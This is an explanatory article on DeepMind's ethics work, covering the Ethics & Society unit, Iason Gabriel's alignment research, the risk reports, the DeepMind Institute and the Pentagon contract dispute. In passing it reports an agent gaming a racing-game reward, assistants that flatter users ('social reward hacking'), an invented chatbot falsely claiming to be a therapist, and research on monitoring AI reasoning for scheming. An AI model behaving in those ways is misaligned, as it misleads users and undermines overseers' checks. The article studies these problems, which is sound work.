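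DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, a later page on the company's website, describes its support for the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) to hold public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears from experts, questions them and makes recommendations. Asking people outside the field what they wanted was a sensible way to act on the fifth principle. The circle of people involved was small, and Matthew Taylor, who ran the RSA, was also one of the health reviewers.

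According to the same page, DeepMind gave unrestricted grants to "several universities". It does not name them there or say how much they received, despite the promise to be open about partners and funding. DeepMind also mentions the Partnership on AI, an industry body it helped to found, but the partnership already existed when the unit began and so was not the unit's achievement. Quartz complained in 2017 that the partnership had done little in recent months beyond retweeting its board members.

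The unit also had researchers working on fairness, including William Isaac, who is listed as part of the "Ethics and Society Team" in *William Isaac*, an undated Social Science Research Council biography. In 2019 Isaac and Silvia Chiappa, another DeepMind scientist, published the paper *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men. Women may apply more often to departments that reject most applicants, and admissions staff may treat them worse than equally qualified men. These are separate paths from a person's sex to the decision. Someone might consider the first acceptable and the second unfair, but a simple comparison of admission rates combines the two.

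Chiappa and Isaac applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics and defenders of COMPAS had relied on different statistical tests of fairness. Chiappa and Isaac argued that nobody can choose sensibly between such tests without first asking what unfairness the training data already contains. This was serious work on one of the unit's six themes, and on the sort of system that Legassick and Harding had mentioned in their launch post, but it had no direct bearing on whether DeepMind was treating anyone fairly.

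It is unclear whether the unit ever reached 25 people. Its role seems to have changed. In 2017 DeepMind described a team working alongside its product staff, but the later web page describes ethicists and policy researchers who "work closely with our AI research team" to understand the effects of technical advances and reduce risk. An undated job advertisement, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a more direct role, in which the successful applicant would identify risks in the company's life sciences research, help put safeguards in place and make recommendations to the research teams. In another advertisement, for an *Ethics Research Scientist*, DeepMind asked for experience of teaching applied ethics.

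This was closer to what the unit's critics had wanted, because it brought ethicists into contact with DeepMind's own projects. It was also much harder for outsiders to see, since a recommendation to a laboratory team, unlike a published paper on COMPAS, normally stays within the company.

There is no reliable date for the end of Ethics & Society. DeepMind still had a web page for it on 1 August 2019, the date of an archived copy linked from *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects. The entry now lists the unit as "put to rest" without giving a date. The directory's editors added the entry in February 2022 and last changed it in July 2026, so the label could date from any time between the two. The job advertisement and Isaac's biography show that the name continued to be used for a team, but neither is dated.

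Harding later moved to the University of Cambridge and wrote *AI Needs You* (2024), a book on how democracies have governed earlier technologies. Manyika, who had been one of the unit's independent advisers, went to Google, which owned the unit. Stanford HAI's *Distinguished Fellows* lists him as Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society.

### The secret board and the talks with Google

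DeepMind most wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but neither the unit nor its Fellows had a say over it. According to Quartz, Suleyman told *Wired UK* at the unit's launch that the 2014 ethics board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away.

Almost nothing else about the board is certain. DeepMind had "consistently refused to say who is on the board", according to a *Guardian* report quoted by TechCentral.ie, and would not publicly confirm that the board had officially met. In 2019 *The Economist* reported that the board would own any AGI that DeepMind created. If so, DeepMind's most powerful ethics body was also the one that outsiders could least examine. A board with that much authority has some reason to protect its members from lobbying, but DeepMind could have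 published the board's powers and rules without naming anyone.

In March 2019, Google tried a more open arrangement, which lasted little more than a week. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* named the members of a council that would consider difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). More than 2,300 Google employees and 300 outside supporters signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over views they called anti-transgender, anti-gay and anti-immigrant. Google dissolved the whole council on 4 April. The company said the council could not "function as we wanted", according to Axios'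 *Google ends controversial AI advisory board*.

The petitioners could object to James only because Google had published the names. Nobody could object to a member of DeepMind's board in the same way, because its members' names were not public. Google could have kept the council by replacing James or defending the choice, but it went "back to the drawing board".

Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were asking Google for something stronger than an advisory body. Parmy Olson of *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the two companies had negotiated for years over giving DeepMind more autonomy, and that Google had ended the talks in late April. The founders had suggested a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to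 win more independence from Google*. Singh (2021) noted in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that another option was to spin off part of DeepMind.

Google replied that giving up control of DeepMind made no sense after all the money it had put in. It had paid more than $500 million for the company, which lost £477 million in 2019 alone. Few owners would give up control after spending that much, but the size of Google's investment does not address the founders' worry about one company holding so much power.

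Demis Hassabis gave staff the news on a video call and added that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Olson identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Unlike the Fellows, executives can stop a project, but these executives worked for the company that stood to profit from it. The Journal's report did not cover what had happened to the 2014 board. In its statement to The Verge, DeepMind did not deny the talks, and said it had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

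Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to avoid falling behind in AI, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined company until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

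## What has DeepMind's ethics research produced since, and has it influenced the company?

DeepMind kept employing ethicists as the Ethics & Society name dropped out of use. The best known is Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who taught at Oxford and worked at the United Nations before joining the company in 2017. For a time he was the only philosopher at a frontier AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of a *Guardian* profile from June 2026. Two members of the unit, Sean Legassick and William Isaac, later worked with him on a long report about language models.

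When Gabriel arrived, people who worried about AI were split into two groups. Those in AI safety feared a future superintelligence that nobody could control, while those in AI ethics studied harm that was already happening, such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel's first major paper addressed a question that matters to both groups.

### Whose values should an AI follow?

Alignment is the task of making powerful AI act in line with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divided it into a technical problem of how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative problem of which values to build in.

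Gabriel doubted what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people choose later. His main example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This method suits utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that creates the most happiness, because both maximise a total. Rights are harder to fit in because they rule out doing certain things to a person even when the total would go up, and a system that has only learned to raise a total may violate them. Gabriel suggested that engineers might therefore favour one moral theory simply by choosing a training method, though he did not claim to have proved it.

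He also rejected the idea that a system could avoid the problem by learning values from human behaviour. Someone would still have to decide whose behaviour it should copy, and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

The word "values" can also cover several different goals. Gabriel compared six.

| Target | What the AI does | Gabriel's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose. One system, trained to score points in a racing game, went round in circles and never finished the race |
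| Expressed intentions | What the user means | People can be misinformed, or mean to do harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | People act on addictions and malice, and those who have had little may learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
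| Interests | What is objectively good for the user | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about morality |

Suppose a man with a gambling problem tells an assistant to find him £500 for tonight. If it followed his instructions literally, it might sell his laptop. If it followed his intentions, it would look for a cheap loan, and if it went by his past behaviour, it might place the bet for him. If it followed his informed preferences, it would have to guess whether he would still want to gamble if he were thinking clearly. If it served his interests, it would probably refuse and suggest help. Only if it followed moral values would it have to consider his partner, who owns half the savings.

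Gabriel preferred the last target, moral principles, for this sort of reason. Such principles can let people direct an AI as they like within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people should be free to act unless they harm others. But someone then has to choose the principles.

Gabriel argued for settling this with principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality, rather than by looking for the true moral theory and programming it into machines. He thought it very unlikely that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. If they built it into a powerful technology anyway, they would be imposing their values on people who rejected them. He suggested three ways to find fair principles,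 all borrowed from political theory.

One approach is to start from what people already agree on. Human rights are the best candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended them on their own grounds. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, give an AI little guidance about what to do, and there is less support for rights to food or health care, which give more guidance.

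Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought people in this position would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. They might also insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off. On a strict reading, an AI would have to help the world's poorest people to count as aligned, a standard few commercial products would meet.

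The last is to combine people's views through voting and public debate. Economists have proved that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies every reasonable condition at once. Gabriel still thought voting could give a decision legitimacy that a good argument alone could not.

His case against imposing a single moral theory is strong, but his alternative may not avoid imposing one. He started from the belief that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral view that some traditions reject. He also left open who would organise the vote and who could take part, and until someone organises one, the company that trains the AI makes the choice.

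Gabriel thanked Nick Bostrom, Diane Coyle, Edward Felten and James Manyika, along with many others, for their advice. All four had been among the six Fellows of Ethics & Society, so at least some Fellows or former Fellows helped with DeepMind's ethics research.

He also cited *Decolonial AI* (2020) as evidence that some people might already be imposing their values on others through AI. In that paper, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac used theories about the lasting effects of colonial power to anticipate harm from the technology. Gabriel was also concerned by a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics principles. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were poorly represented.

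### A forecast from before ChatGPT

Gabriel's next large project was more practical. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) set out 21 ways in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, could hurt people. Gabriel, Isaac and Legassick were among the 23 authors. They sorted the risks into six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxic language. In one test they cited, OpenAI's GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases.
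- Information hazards, such as revealing private details found in the training text.
- Misinformation, including bad medical or legal advice.
- Malicious uses, such as scams, disinformation and surveillance.
- Harms from conversation, for instance when people trust a chatbot too much.
- Wider effects on jobs, inequality, creative work and the environment.

The report built on earlier work by other researchers, and much of its list of risks was not new. It labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", so part of the report is a forecast. It was finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

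One anticipated risk was that people would rely on chatbots because they seemed human. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated this with an invented exchange in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. They feared that people would assume such a system had empathy and sound judgement, take its advice on serious matters, and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. They cited a 2012 experiment in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were talking to machines.

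The 2021 report was right that people would form attachments to chatbots, but its prediction of harm has held up less well, at least on Gabriel's account. By March 2025, he was describing an "unexpected magnetism" in conversation with fluent AI, in Google Workspace's interview *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025). He was less pessimistic than the report about the results, saying there was evidence that AI companions had improved users' sense of wellbeing and that some people used them to rehearse difficult conversations. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and people who dislike a companion probably stop using it.

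Another prediction was that coding tools, whose output a person still had to check and correct in 2021, would need less and less of this help. A related worry was that criminals would use them to write malware. The tools have become more independent. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a *Fortune* report on DeepMind's troubles, described AI coding agents as the basis for a new wave of consumer products, including one that lets people who cannot program hand over multi-step office work. This confirms the prediction about the technology, but it is not evidence about how much crime has followed.

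The forecast can look stronger in hindsight than it was. It gave no dates or probabilities for "anticipated" risks and noted only that they needed more analysis. Such a list is hard to prove wrong, because any risk that has not happened may still happen. It was more useful as a checklist for developers than as a prediction. The paper also deliberately left out superintelligence and other risks that it treated as depending on abilities several years away.

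### The assistant, the user, the developer and everyone else

Gabriel's team soon began to ask what would come after language models. They expected companies to connect the models to other software so that the models could act for people as well as talk to them. Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and many other researchers spent almost two years on the resulting 267-page report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Gabriel told Google Workspace that they had asked specialists in privacy, safety, economics and other fields what their subject would look like in a world with a million or a billion such assistants.

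When Gabriel compared the six targets in 2020, he mostly had one person and one machine in mind. The new report treats alignment as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by serving one of them at the expense of another.

Flattery is a good example. Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether she should put her savings into a café. Her plan is poor, but the assistant praises it because its training rewarded answers that users liked. At first she enjoys the conversation and the developer has a satisfied customer. If the café fails, she may lose her savings, and the staff she hired and the suppliers she cannot pay can lose too. Gabriel calls this failure "social reward hacking", according to The Next Web. The term comes from engineering, where reward hacking means that a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

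If we consider only the user and the assistant, this looks like a machine that is too agreeable. Including the developer helps explain why it happens, because the developer chose to reward approval and may profit from it. Including society matters most when the user and developer both want the wrong thing. For example, if a café owner asks for fifty fake reviews, providing them would please the owner and keep a customer for the developer, but it would mislead the people who read the reviews.

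Identifying four parties does not settle how much weight each should get. The developer also has an advantage over the other three because it trains the system. The report acknowledged part of this problem, saying that people who create technologies shape the options open to everybody else.

Gabriel said in the interview that a user's relationship with a companion chatbot should be good for their long-term health and should not undermine their autonomy, and that the chatbot should sometimes push back. These standards are sensible, but a company that earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot has a reason to apply them loosely.

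### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a new outlet for this kind of work. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described it as a forum for researchers inside and outside the two organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that DeepMind now considers AGI close and that the institute's subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth AI might bring.

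Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote the essay introducing the nearest successor to the Ethics and Society unit. Manyika, now a Google executive, had advised the old unit as one of its unpaid Fellows before he joined the company.

The first essays include one by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who want developers to keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. Hassabis proposes a way to test the most advanced models. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough and that societies should decide what changes they want from AGI. Cave is academic director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Ethics & Society named as a partner in 2017.

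The DeepMind Institute says its essays are conversation starters and "should not be read as Google's official view". This lets authors recommend policies that Google dislikes without embarrassing the company, but it also means Google has not promised to act on what they write. The institute's website describes it as a place to publish and discuss ideas, and does not mention any power to review Google's products.

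### Has any of this changed Gemini?

The clearest reported effect on a product is that Google trains its models not to pretend to be human, partly thanks to Gabriel's work, according to The Next Web's account of the *Guardian* profile. This fits what he told Google Workspace in March 2025, that his team had been "very clear" on the point.

The claim is believable, but the evidence is weak. The Next Web was summarising another publication's article, and the word "partly" allows for many other causes. Google might have adopted the same rule even if it had not employed a philosopher.

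The rule also addresses only part of what Weidinger and colleagues feared. It should stop a chatbot from claiming to be a human therapist, but it does not stop people from trusting a chatbot too much when they know it is not human. The 2012 experiment suggests that many will respond to it socially anyway. To reduce that reliance, Google might have to make Gemini less pleasant to talk to, which would be much harder to ask of a company competing for users.

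Research can affect a company in ways outsiders never see. Gabriel thanked Legg and Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, for helping with his 2020 paper, so he clearly had access to powerful people. It is not known whether they did anything differently because of the paper.

### Weapons, surveillance and the Pentagon

Google's most disputed ethical decisions in these years concerned its customers. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract called Project Maven, it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. DeepMind's health reviewers had warned in 2018 that a voluntary commitment might not survive new managers or an order from the company's owner, though the promise removed in 2025 was Google's own rather than DeepMind's.

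In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reported. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and said the deal had prompted him to leave.

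OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google could have refused, but it had good reason to expect that doing so would be expensive.

Some of DeepMind's London staff started a union campaign in May. Nolan traced the campaign to the removal of the 2018 promise and said the Pentagon agreement finally prompted it. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union should represent. A Google spokesperson said the process was at an early stage and that the company would negotiate in good faith.

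It is fair to say that Google ignored Turner, who campaigned inside the company for months without success and even tried to win over Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. But Turner worked on safety, and there is no similar account of the ethicists on Gabriel's team advising against the contract and being overruled.

The team's published work gave Google little advice to follow or reject. Weidinger and colleagues listed surveillance and code for weapons under malicious use, and they left out risks that depend on a specific application. A government buying Gemini for lawful purposes does not fit easily under malicious use. Gabriel's 2020 paper is more relevant because he asked who has the right to choose an AI's principles, but he did not discuss which customers a company should accept.

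A larger obstacle is that DeepMind never gave its ethics researchers authority over such decisions. Ethics & Society could study a product but had no stated power to stop it, and nothing public suggests that Gabriel's team has gained that power since. Employees who opposed the Pentagon agreement wrote a letter, resigned or tried to form a union, but none of these actions gave them a formal say in the contract.

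Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, has compared the company to a knife maker, which cannot control how people use its knives but can cover the blade and warn them. The Next Web took the comparison from the *Guardian* profile. It works quite well for a chatbot that anyone can open, but badly for a contract with a single large buyer, because the seller knows who the buyer is and can negotiate the terms of use.

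On 5 August 2026, Hassabis told staff that he was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of daily operations, reporting directly to him, and did not appoint a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in California, and three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power there from London and reduced the laboratory's independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

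Google disputed this. Its spokesperson said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy, and DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Research autonomy covers what DeepMind's researchers may study, so even if Google fully keeps its promise, Gabriel's team could be completely free to publish without having any say over the next defence contract.
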